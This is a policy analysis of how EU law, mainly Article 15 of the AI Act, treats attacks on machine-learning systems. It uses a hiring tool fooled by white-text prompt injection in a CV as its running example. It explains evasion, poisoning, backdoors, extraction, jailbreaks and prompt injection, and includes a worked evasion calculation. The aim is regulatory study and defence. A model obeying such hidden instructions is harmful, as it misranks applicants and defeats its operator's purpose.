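# How EU AI and cybersecurity policy deals with attacks on machine-learning systems, with the UK and China as comparisons

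## What attacks on machine learning are, and how EU product law works

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules. A machine-learning spam filter, for example, uses a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, instead of a list of forbidden words. The training procedure adjusts these numbers until the filter sorts thousands of sample emails correctly. Image classifiers, credit-scoring tools and the large language models behind chatbots are built the same way, at very different scales.

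Machine-learning systems take their behaviour from data, so they can be attacked through data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how these systems learn or infer, and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes stickers on road signs that fooled image classifiers, and a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition check as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

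The European Union regulates AI systems largely as products. Its main AI law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024 and uses an approximately forty-year-old method that the EU also applies to toys and machinery. Whether this method can address attacks on machine learning depends on how the attacks work and on who has which obligations to whom under product law.

### A recruitment tool and a hidden line of text

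Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applications, using a language model licensed from a larger developer, and sells the tool to employers. The AI Act classes this use as high-risk, so the Act's full product requirements apply. An employer uploads a job description and 300 CVs. For each CV, the tool extracts the text, pastes it below a fixed instruction to score the application from 0 to 100, and sends both to the model. The tool then sorts the applications by score, and a recruiter reads the top twenty.

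One applicant, whose CV would have scored 55, uses white text on the white page to tell the model that this candidate meets every criterion and must receive the highest score. The recruiter sees nothing unusual, but the text extractor ignores colour, so the hidden text reaches the model with the rest of the CV, and the model returns 96. The applicant lands near the top of the list, and somebody who would otherwise have got an interview drops to twenty-first place.

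This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content a language model reads so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the material it processes as a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Attackers can hide the instructions in invisible parts of a document, encode them and ask the model to decode them, or plant a short instruction that sends the model to a second page for the rest. The demonstrations that the NIST taxonomy cites involve chatbots, email assistants and document-retrieval systems. None involves a recruitment tool, but the mechanism does not depend on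 the kind of document.

The attack required only a file that the employer had asked for. The applicant did not break into any system and needed no password or knowledge of the model.

### What each attack needs and what it harms

Security specialists divide harms into three kinds. An attack on integrity makes a system produce the outputs the attacker wants; an attack on availability stops other people from using it reliably; an attack on confidentiality extracts information the system should not reveal. Vassilev and colleagues keep this scheme, although they write "privacy" where older cybersecurity texts write "confidentiality". For generative systems they add misuse, which means getting round the restrictions the system's owner placed on it. The table classifies the main attacks in these terms.

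| Attack | What the attacker must control | What it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to a trained model, or at least the ability to query it | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Integrity or availability |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters, or a pre-trained part of it | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Usually both some training data and the later input | Integrity |
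| Model extraction | Queries to the model | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Queries to the model | Confidentiality |
| Prompt injection | A document, web page or email that the model will read | Integrity, availability or confidentiality |
| Jailbreak | Queries to the model, as its user | Restrictions on misuse |

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model and leaves the model itself unaltered. The altered input, called an adversarial example, often looks normal to a person. Real attackers tend to use simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues report that analysts found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

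Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An early attack harmed the availability of spam filters by adding words from legitimate mail to spam emails, so that the retrained filters blocked legitimate messages and were no longer useful. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen cases without affecting general performance, which makes it much harder to notice. Documented cases are few because attackers need access to the training process, but systems that keep learning from their users give them that access. Microsoft withdrew one such system, its Tay chatbot, in 2016 after less than 24 hours on Twitter. When developers train on web data, an attacker may also be able to buy a lapsed domain on their list of sources and replace its content.

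In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself, for instance by offering other developers a pre-trained model with malicious behaviour built in. The most troublesome form is a backdoor, which stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen. A backdoor in the recruitment tool might guarantee a high score to any application with a particular odd phrase under "hobbies". Some backdoors survive later fine-tuning and even safety training, so a company that licenses a model cannot rely on its own adjustments to remove them.

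Attacks on confidentiality need little more than a user account. In model extraction, an attacker submits many queries and uses the answers to rebuild the model. The attacker can't make an exact copy, but a substitute that performs about as well is often enough, and the attacker can study it to prepare evasion attacks on the original. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so in the simplest attack, the attacker concludes that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it falls below a threshold. For a recruitment tool trained on old applications, a correct guess could reveal that a named person once applied for a job elsewhere.

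Jailbreaks and prompt injections both use words to change what a language model does, but they differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user makes the model ignore its safety restrictions, for example through role-play or an encoding that the safety training did not cover. A recruiter who gets a hiring tool to rank candidates by age, against the provider's settings, has jailbroken it. A prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind "indirect" and use "direct" for instructions that the user types in.

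### How small changes add up

An evasion attack can overturn a model's decision with a trivial change to the input. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier, one of the simplest machine-learning models. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters of this type in 2004.

Suppose an older recruitment tool, with no language model in it, describes each CV by six features on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and subtracts a threshold of 0.70 to get a score. An applicant with a positive score gets an interview. Now suppose an applicant who knows the weights shifts every feature by 0.05, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The figures in this example are invented.

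| Feature | Weight | Original value | Contribution | Altered value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the advert's keywords | +2 | 0.40 | +0.80 | 0.45 | +0.90 |
| Gaps in employment | −1 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Relevant experience | +3 | 0.50 | +1.50 | 0.55 | +1.65 |
| Frequent job changes | −2 | 0.70 | −1.40 | 0.65 | −1.30 |
| Formal qualifications | +1 | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.35 | +0.35 |
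| Spelling errors | −1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Sum | | | +0.40 | | +0.90 |
| Score after subtracting 0.70 | | | −0.30 | | +0.20 |

The rejection has become an interview. No single alteration would have achieved this: the most effective one, to experience, adds only 0.15 and leaves the score at −0.15. The six together add 0.50, because every one of them pushes the same way. In general, if each feature moves by an amount ε in the direction of its weight, the score rises by

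ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which here is 0.05 × 10. Any ε above 0.03 would have closed the gap of 0.30. Now give the classifier 600 features with the same average weight. The weights then add up to 1,000 in absolute size, and any ε above 0.0003 closes the same gap. A small colour photograph contains more than 100,000 numbers, so an attacker can spread a decisive change so thinly that no viewer notices it.

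Deep neural networks are not linear, but an attacker who has the model can calculate how strongly its output responds to each number in the input. The attacker then uses these responses, called the gradient, in place of the weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early and widely used attack, takes a single step based on the gradient. Attackers without access to the model can estimate the gradient from its answers to queries, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They can also train a substitute model, attack that, and reuse the result, since adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

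This method is somewhat harder to apply to text, because nobody can change a word by 0.0003. Attackers swap or respell words instead. The hidden sentence in the CV works because the model follows it as an instruction, not because many small changes add up. A provider that has hardened its tool against small alterations therefore cannot assume it has any protection against prompt injection.

### Why a patch does not remove the weakness

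A security hole in ordinary software usually comes from a specific mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input. A programmer can close the hole by adding the check and sending users an update. The classifier above contains no such mistake. It gives experience a weight of 3 because experience predicted good hires in the training data. The provider could lower the weight so that an exaggerated CV gained less, but honest experience would then count for less too.

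*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) draws on a July 2022 workshop of security practitioners, lawyers and officials to explain how the two kinds of vulnerability differ. Fixing a model may require retraining, which can be expensive, may make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and is sometimes not feasible. Where a company updates its model continually or runs many local versions, an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another. People also often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. The paper's example is a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. Similarly, a job applicant who copies the advert's keywords into a CV is following standard careers advice, but is also altering an input to raise a score. Musser and colleagues expect that developers will more often leave systems with known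 vulnerabilities in service and try to limit the damage.

Vassilev and colleagues describe how one team got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another broke thirteen published defences, in each case by designing the attack with the defence in mind. Adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model on them with the correct labels, helps but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on clean data. Randomised smoothing averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input. It gives a mathematical guarantee that changes to the input below a certain size won't alter the prediction, though typically only for some inputs. Defences against prompt injection include filters and training that teaches a model to rank instructions by source. None offers full protection, and the NIST taxonomy suggests that designers may want to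 assume that injections will sometimes succeed.

The provider of the recruitment tool should therefore strip invisible text from every CV, but an applicant can still put an instruction in small visible print at the foot of page three, where a hurried recruiter may never look. A legal duty to eliminate vulnerabilities is better suited to ordinary code than to a trained model. The AI Act's duty to reach an "appropriate level" of security is at least possible to meet, but somebody has to decide how much remaining weakness is acceptable.

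### AI as the target and AI as the weapon

In every attack described so far, an AI system is the target. Public debate is at least as much about people who use AI to attack something else, for example with a language model that drafts phishing emails or an automated agent that searches a company's network for a way in. The phrase "adversarial AI" can cover both, so a strategy for countering it may contain nothing about poisoned training data.

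The two attacks need mostly different remedies. Email filtering, staff training and faster software updates help against phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They do nothing about the hidden sentence in the CV, because the file contains no malware and the employer invited the applicant to send it.

Some incidents involve both. Researchers already use one model to write jailbreaks for another and a third to judge the results, and a person may jailbreak a chatbot to obtain malware from it. The classification depends on the weakness the attacker exploited. If it lies in how a model learns or infers, the case is one of adversarial machine learning, whatever tools the attacker used and whatever happened next. A thief who copies a model's parameters from a badly secured server has exploited an ordinary security flaw, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to conventional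 cybersecurity.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that machine-learning researchers treat their field both as a tool for cybersecurity and as a source of new risks. One product can be both. For example, researchers found a universal evasion attack against the security company Cylance's AI malware detector. Public money for "AI in cybersecurity" may therefore buy more systems that themselves need protection from evasion.

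### How EU product law works

EU product law makes compliance with safety requirements a condition of sale. Since 1985, such laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, according to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. The current version of this approach is the New Legislative Framework, and the AI Act builds on it. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to achieve suitable cybersecurity, but it does not prescribe a test for hidden text or a maximum success rate for attacks.

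Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. So the company that sells the recruitment tool is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built such a tool for its own hiring would be both. The developer of the underlying language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, for which the Act has separate rules. The applicant, the only person in the example who meant to deceive, is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Act's product duties do not apply to them.

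This division of roles causes a problem with prompt injection. The weakness is in the language model, which takes instructions and data through the same channel, but the cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems applies to the finished recruitment tool. The tool's provider may be unable to retrain a model that it only licenses. Nolte and colleagues point out a more general mismatch between the Act, which requires whole systems to comply, and technical research on attacks and defences, which mostly concerns models.

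Harmonised standards supply the detail that the Act leaves out. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including cybersecurity. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as meeting the matching requirement unless public authorities prove otherwise. Providers may ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but with less legal certainty.

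The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). For the recruitment tool, much depends on how the standard deals with prompt injection. If the standard does not cover the relevant part of the cybersecurity requirement, the provider gets no presumption on that part and must itself show that the tool complies. If the standard covers that part but sets a weak test, a provider whose tool passes will probably still have the presumption until an authority shows that the tool falls short of the requirement.

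Before a product is sold, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the requirements, and affix the CE marking. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect products and act against those that do not comply. They do this under a regulation that sets the enforcement framework for all non-food products, as the law firm CMS's *EU product rules overhaul* explains. This sequence suits machinery better than language models, because a press that passes its assessment will be much the same a few months later. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation of a language model measures vulnerability at one moment, and a new attack can change the result without any change to the product.

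Parts of this system are late or under revision. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. The Commission also plans to review the rules on standardisation, the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance together through a "European product act". In June, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the act as forthcoming.

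## Which EU rules apply to which AI systems, and from when

Whether EU law covers an attack depends mostly on the system under attack, so the same attack can fall under several laws at one company and none at another. Duties under the AI Act depend on the purpose for which a provider sells a system and, for large models, on their capability. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software products, and its application to software depends on the form in which the software reaches the customer. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive for critical sectors, and DORA, the equivalent law for finance, apply to organisations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data.

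A provider can work out which rules apply by asking five questions in order. Is the system high-risk? Does it use a general-purpose model, and does that model carry systemic risk? Is it a product under the CRA? Does NIS2 or DORA cover the organisation that runs it? Does it process personal data? The laws apply side by side, so the remaining questions still matter after a yes.

The AI Act covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as a spam filter. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act also binds foreign providers that sell in the EU. The Act exempts systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes and systems that exist solely for scientific research.

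### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

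The recruitment tool falls under the second route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use almost the same tool as an example, one that compares CVs with job descriptions and returns scores and a list of the top candidates. Letting a recruiter overrule the ranking doesn't change the classification, because the ranking is still a main input to the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt.

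Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do little, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Systems that profile people, such as the recruitment tool, can never use this exemption. An AI program that only converts CVs from one file format to another might qualify. If the converter is part of the ranking tool, the European Commission would assess the two together, since its draft treats linked components that serve a high-risk purpose as one system. If another company sells the converter separately, that company may have no AI-specific security duty, even though the converter passes an applicant's hidden instruction on to the ranking tool, whose provider then has to deal with it.

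Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission considers a chatbot sold for every office task to be high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, and says that excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If an employer sets up a chatbot that was not high-risk to rank job candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties.

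### Models, products, operators and personal data

The recruitment tool runs on a language model licensed from another company, which has its own duties. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and Article 55 then requires its provider to protect it. Providers of models below that tier have documentation and copyright duties but no cybersecurity duty. The tool's provider keeps its own obligations in either case. Under the amended Article 25, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the tool's provider needs to comply. This should help, although information alone does not stop the model from following hidden instructions.

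Whether the CRA applies depends more on how software is delivered than on what it does. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's final guidance treats an app that a user downloads and installs as a product, but not a web application that the user reaches only through a browser, unless it supports the functionality of a product. The recruitment tool would therefore fall under the CRA as a desktop program but usually not as a website. If the desktop program sends CVs to the company's servers for scoring, the servers also matter, because the CRA includes remote processing that is essential to a product's core functions (DLA Piper, 2026). The guidance leaves out a manufacturer's internal systems, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives HR systems as an example.

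Online services outside the CRA may still come under NIS2 or, in finance, DORA, as DLA Piper points out. These laws require organisations to manage risks to their information systems as a whole. A bank that uses the recruitment tool must include it in its DORA risk management, but a small furniture maker with the same tool probably falls under neither law.

The GDPR covers part of this gap. Article 32 requires organisations to secure personal data, and the systems that process it, to a level appropriate to the risk, and the AI Act leaves that duty intact. The duty clearly applies when an injected instruction makes an assistant reveal another customer's address. It is less clear whether it applies when the hidden sentence in the CV falsifies a job applicant's score. A data protection authority could argue that it does, because Article 32 extends to the integrity of processing systems, but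 the article does not mention attacks on models.

### Four systems compared

The first table applies the five questions to the recruitment tool, a spam filter, a customer-service agent that runs on a language model, and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models).

| Question | Recruitment tool | Spam filter | Customer-service agent | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Yes, under Annex III | No | Usually not | Not in itself; the test applies to systems |
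| General-purpose model? | Uses one | Usually not | Uses one | Is one, with systemic risk |
| CRA product? | If installed | If installed | If part of an installed app | Only apps or other products that include it |
| NIS2 or DORA? | Depends on provider and employer | Depends on operator | Depends on operator | Depends on provider |
| Personal data? | Yes | Yes, in emails | Yes, in customer records | Usually, in training data or chats |

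The second table sorts attacks by the duty that covers them once all the rules apply. The last column assumes a browser-only service whose operator falls outside NIS2 and DORA. Some entries are interpretations, because no court has ruled on them.

| System | AI-specific duty | General security duties only | Probably no security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | Evasion, poisoning, confidentiality attacks and, on a likely reading of Article 15, prompt injection | None of the main attacks | Perhaps a jailbreak by the recruiter, who is an authorised user |
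| Spam filter | None | Evasion or poisoning under the CRA, NIS2 or DORA; membership inference under the GDPR | Evasion that only lets advertising through |
| Customer-service agent | None for the agent itself | Prompt injection that exposes customer data; other attacks if the CRA, NIS2 or DORA applies | Prompt injection that only produces a false promise of a discount |
| Frontier model | Theft of the model; jailbreaks and poisoning that create systemic risk | Extraction of personal data from training material | Jailbreaks whose harm falls short of systemic risk |

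The AI Act does not require the spam filter's provider to make it resist attack. Adding a single function to the customer-service agent can create that duty. If a bank's agent also assesses whether individual customers qualify for a loan, that use is high-risk under Annex III. The provider cannot avoid this by splitting the work among several smaller agents, because the European Commission's draft treats agents that act together for a high-risk purpose as one system.

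### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

As of December 2026, the AI-specific duties listed for the recruitment tool do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for duties under the product route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
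| 2 February 2025 | AI Act bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining AI Act rules, and enforcement of those in force |
| 11 September 2026 | CRA reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for Annex III systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Main CRA duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

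The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that standards and guidance were late and some member states had been slow to set up national authorities. In their view, keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than it was worth. The record on standards supports them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Providers would therefore have had to reach an "appropriate level" of security in August 2026 without a recognised test of what was appropriate. But some basic measures, such as stripping invisible text from a CV, don't require a European standard, and the legislators could have kept some basic duties on the original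 date.

Critics disagree about what went wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU gained time without dealing with its excessive demands on high-risk systems. Civil society has pressed for stricter enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier models, including through fines and removal from the market. Legislators did not postpone those rules. The delay most affects people whom high-risk systems assess, such as job applicants, who have little means of knowing whether anyone has tested the tool that ranks them.

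The delay will last longer for products already on sale. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules for it take effect stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that every later unit of the same type and model is treated as having reached the market when the first unit did. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without meeting the Act's security requirement. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

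This exemption may discourage the changes that security requires. Rebuilding a tool to resist prompt injection could count as a significant change, which would make the whole Act apply to it. The effect is probably weaker for tools that depend on licensed language models, because model developers retire old models and switching to a new one may itself count as a significant change.

Until December 2027, the general laws govern the recruitment tool's provider and the employers that use it. The GDPR already applies, as do NIS2 and DORA to the organisations they cover. If the tool is an installed product, its manufacturer has also had reporting duties under the CRA since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The CRA's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to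 push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*, nine days after the Annex III duties begin.

Frontier developers' duties, by contrast, are already enforceable. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. If the language model inside the recruitment tool carries systemic risk, the AI Act for now gives more security protection to the model than to the tool.

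### A narrower "safety component"

The 2026 regulation also changed which products the Act covers. An AI component of a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and the old definition left providers unsure what counted as a safety function. Under the new definition, the component's intended purpose, as the provider determines it, must be to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The definition excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. It also excludes components of products that need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

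The legislators kept one broad part of the old definition, which covers any component whose failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety, whatever its purpose. For example, a lift might use one AI system to detect a person in the doorway and another to send cars to busy floors. The detector has a safety function. The scheduler only shortens queues, so it falls outside the definition unless its failure could hurt somebody.

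Whether a system is classified as high-risk can depend on which failures the provider considers. Accidental errors in the scheduler might at worst leave people waiting, but an attacker who poisons its training data can aim for the most dangerous behaviour the lift's controls allow. The amended text does not limit "failure" to accidents, so a provider that classifies its system by past breakdowns alone may miss a risk that would make it high-risk.

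The new definition seems to exclude harmless systems more than dangerous ones. Two other changes could affect coverage more. The legislators moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The security requirements for an AI-controlled press, for example, will therefore come from a text that the Commission has yet to adopt. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where other product laws protect people well enough that it can limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, the cybersecurity requirement.

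Annex III also uses the term "safety component" for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft, which predates the new definition by two months, would include only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only at operators that a member state has identified as critical. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre would qualify, but the draft would exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity, such as tools that help detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses.

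No AI-specific rule would therefore require a power company's AI intrusion detector to resist evasion, even though an attacker who evades it may reach the grid's controls. The exclusion spares security companies a heavy set of product requirements. Under NIS2, the operator must still manage risks to its systems in general, but the detector's maker does not have to test it against adversarial examples.

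### Systems that are not high-risk

Most AI systems are neither high-risk nor frontier models, and the AI Act contains no security duty designed for them. The European Parliament's briefing labels the lowest of the Act's four risk levels "not regulated". The customer-service agent is one level higher, where transparency duties require that people know they are dealing with a machine. The agent's provider does not have to make it resist prompt injection. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct that extend the high-risk requirements to other systems, but these codes are voluntary.

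The argument for this limit is that regulation should be proportionate to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* states that most AI systems pose limited to no risk. A full conformity assessment for every spam filter would cost a lot and add little safety. Companies also have their own reasons to protect many of these systems. A shop bears the loss itself if its agent gives away discounts, whereas a job applicant has no say in which tool ranks the applications.

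The argument is weaker where an attack harms somebody other than the operator. Suppose the shop's agent reads incoming emails and can change account details. An attacker who hijacks it could send other customers a fraudulent payment link. A prompt injection can also do more through this agent than through the recruitment tool, which only returns a score. The AI Act still applies the stricter security duty to the recruitment tool, because it classifies systems by what their providers intend them to do. The Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as separate from a system's intended purpose, so an attack that every specialist expects does not by itself make a system high-risk.

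The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, which do not include general customer service. An AI-specific security duty for customer-service agents would need a further amendment by the Parliament and the Council, or a requirement under another law such as the CRA.

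## What Article 15 of the AI Act requires against attacks

From 2 December 2027, Article 15 will require the provider of the recruitment tool, but not the provider of a customer-service agent, to design its system to resist attacks. The article also covers accuracy and robustness. Legislators rewrote much of the AI Act in July 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not amend this article, so the 2024 wording still stands.

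Article 15(5) covers attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance through "system vulnerabilities". Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks and, "where appropriate", deal with data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The Act defines none of these terms, and no court has yet interpreted them.

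### Whether the applicant is an "unauthorised third party"

The applicant who hides text in a CV is plainly a third party, since they neither sell nor operate the recruitment tool. It is harder to say whether they are unauthorised. The employer asked for a CV, and the applicant sent one through the proper form. If authorisation means permission to submit something to the system, the applicant had it, and Article 15(5) does not apply.

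That reading would exclude most evasion attacks, because they arrive through a channel the attacker is free to use. Anyone may send an email to a spam filter or walk past a camera. The legislators expressly included "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and these words would cover almost nothing if permission to submit an input counted as authorisation. A more sensible test is whether the attacker had permission for what they did to the system. The employer agreed to assess the applicant but did not agree to let the applicant instruct the model. By that test, the applicant is an unauthorised third party, and a court would very probably agree.

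Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers instead to "malicious third parties" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight. "Malicious" fits an applicant who means to deceive, but not one who copies the advert's keywords into visible text. Nor does it fit an applicant who buys a CV from a writing service without knowing that the service adds hidden instructions to every document, since the attacker is then the service. However, the provider does not have to work out each applicant's intent, because its duty concerns the design of the tool.

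### What counts as a vulnerability

Nolte and colleagues define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They take this definition from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a US-run public catalogue of security flaws. Under a test they propose, a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with rules written by a person.

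A program that only counted relevant keywords would not respond to a hidden instruction to award the highest score, so by this test the weakness is AI-specific. But if the applicant hides two hundred copies of the word "Python" in white text, the keyword counter may also give too high a score, so that weakness is an ordinary one. The provider has to deal with both, since the opening sentence of Article 15(5) covers every system vulnerability. The list of attacks in the last sentence of Article 15(5) applies only to AI-specific vulnerabilities.

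The opening sentence of Article 15(5) fits confidentiality attacks badly, because someone who queries the tool to find out whether a named person's application was in the training data does not alter its use, outputs or performance. But Recital 76 also covers attempts to compromise AI systems' "security properties", and the last sentence of Article 15(5) names confidentiality attacks, so a court would be unlikely to exclude them.

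### What the provider has to do

Article 15(5) calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The Act does not explain how these verbs differ. The table gives one possible reading of them for the recruitment tool.

| Verb | Possible measure against hidden text |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Pass on only the text that a person would see on the page |
| Detect | Compare the file's full text with the visible page and flag differences |
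| Respond to | Withhold the score and send the CV to a recruiter |
| Resolve | Correct the text extractor and score the affected applications again |
| Control for | Score each CV separately, so that one injection cannot lower other applicants' scores |

Several of these measures would be pointless if no attack ever succeeded, so the wording is evidence against reading Article 15(5) as requiring systems to resist every attack.

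"Where appropriate" clearly excuses a provider from defending against attacks that its system cannot suffer. For example, a company that does no training of its own has no training data to protect from poisoning. The phrase probably also excuses, to some extent, a provider that finds a relevant defence too expensive, though this is less clear. Technical solutions must suit the risks, which Nolte and colleagues read as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that reading, a provider could decline a costly measure that would barely improve the protection of applicants, but it could hardly decline an effective one because of its profit margin.

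In a 2024 note, the law firm Lewis Silkin observed that the Act does little to explain the listed attacks or indicate what is appropriate, and referred readers to NIST's work. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) suggest that providers build an assurance argument, a structured case that links a legal duty to claims, evidence and counterclaims. In their example, certain characters in a prompt make a language model swear or leak its hidden instructions. The engineers start with a simple filter, refine it by testing which characters affect their model, and retrain the model if they have the resources.

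The provider of the recruitment tool could build the same kind of argument. It would claim that hidden text cannot change a score and support the claim with tests of the extractor. It would then have to answer the counterclaim that an applicant can put the instruction in small visible print. This method does not define how much evidence is enough, but it requires the provider to write down the attacks it has left unanswered.

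### Which attacks the text covers

The table maps each main attack to the closest words in Article 15(5).

| Attack | Closest words | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | "adversarial examples or model evasion" | Yes |
| Data poisoning | "data poisoning" | Yes |
| Model poisoning | "pre-trained components used in training" | Yes, though the list may not fit if the provider does no training |
| Backdoor | Data or model poisoning, and the input that triggers it | Yes |
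| Model extraction | "confidentiality attacks" | Yes |
| Membership inference | "confidentiality attacks" | Yes; recital 76 mentions it by name |
| Prompt injection | Inputs that cause a "mistake", or "model flaws" | Very probably |
| Jailbreak by an authorised user | None that clearly fits | Doubtful |

The Act describes model poisoning more narrowly than NIST does. If the recruitment tool's provider licenses a language model and only writes instructions for it, the model is arguably not a component "used in training", because the provider trains nothing. The model-poisoning item on the list would then not cover a backdoor in that model, though the opening sentence still would, because whoever planted the backdoor is trying to alter the tool's outputs.

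Prompt injection is missing from the list, although it is the most obvious way to attack the recruitment tool. If a hidden instruction gets a CV worth 55 a score of 96, the model has still made a "mistake", because the tool's purpose is to rank applications by merit. A provider might argue that the model was right to obey because developers train language models to follow instructions, but that is the wrong standard for judging the score. The list is also open-ended because it sets out what the solutions "shall include", so an attack that is not on it can still fall under the general duty.

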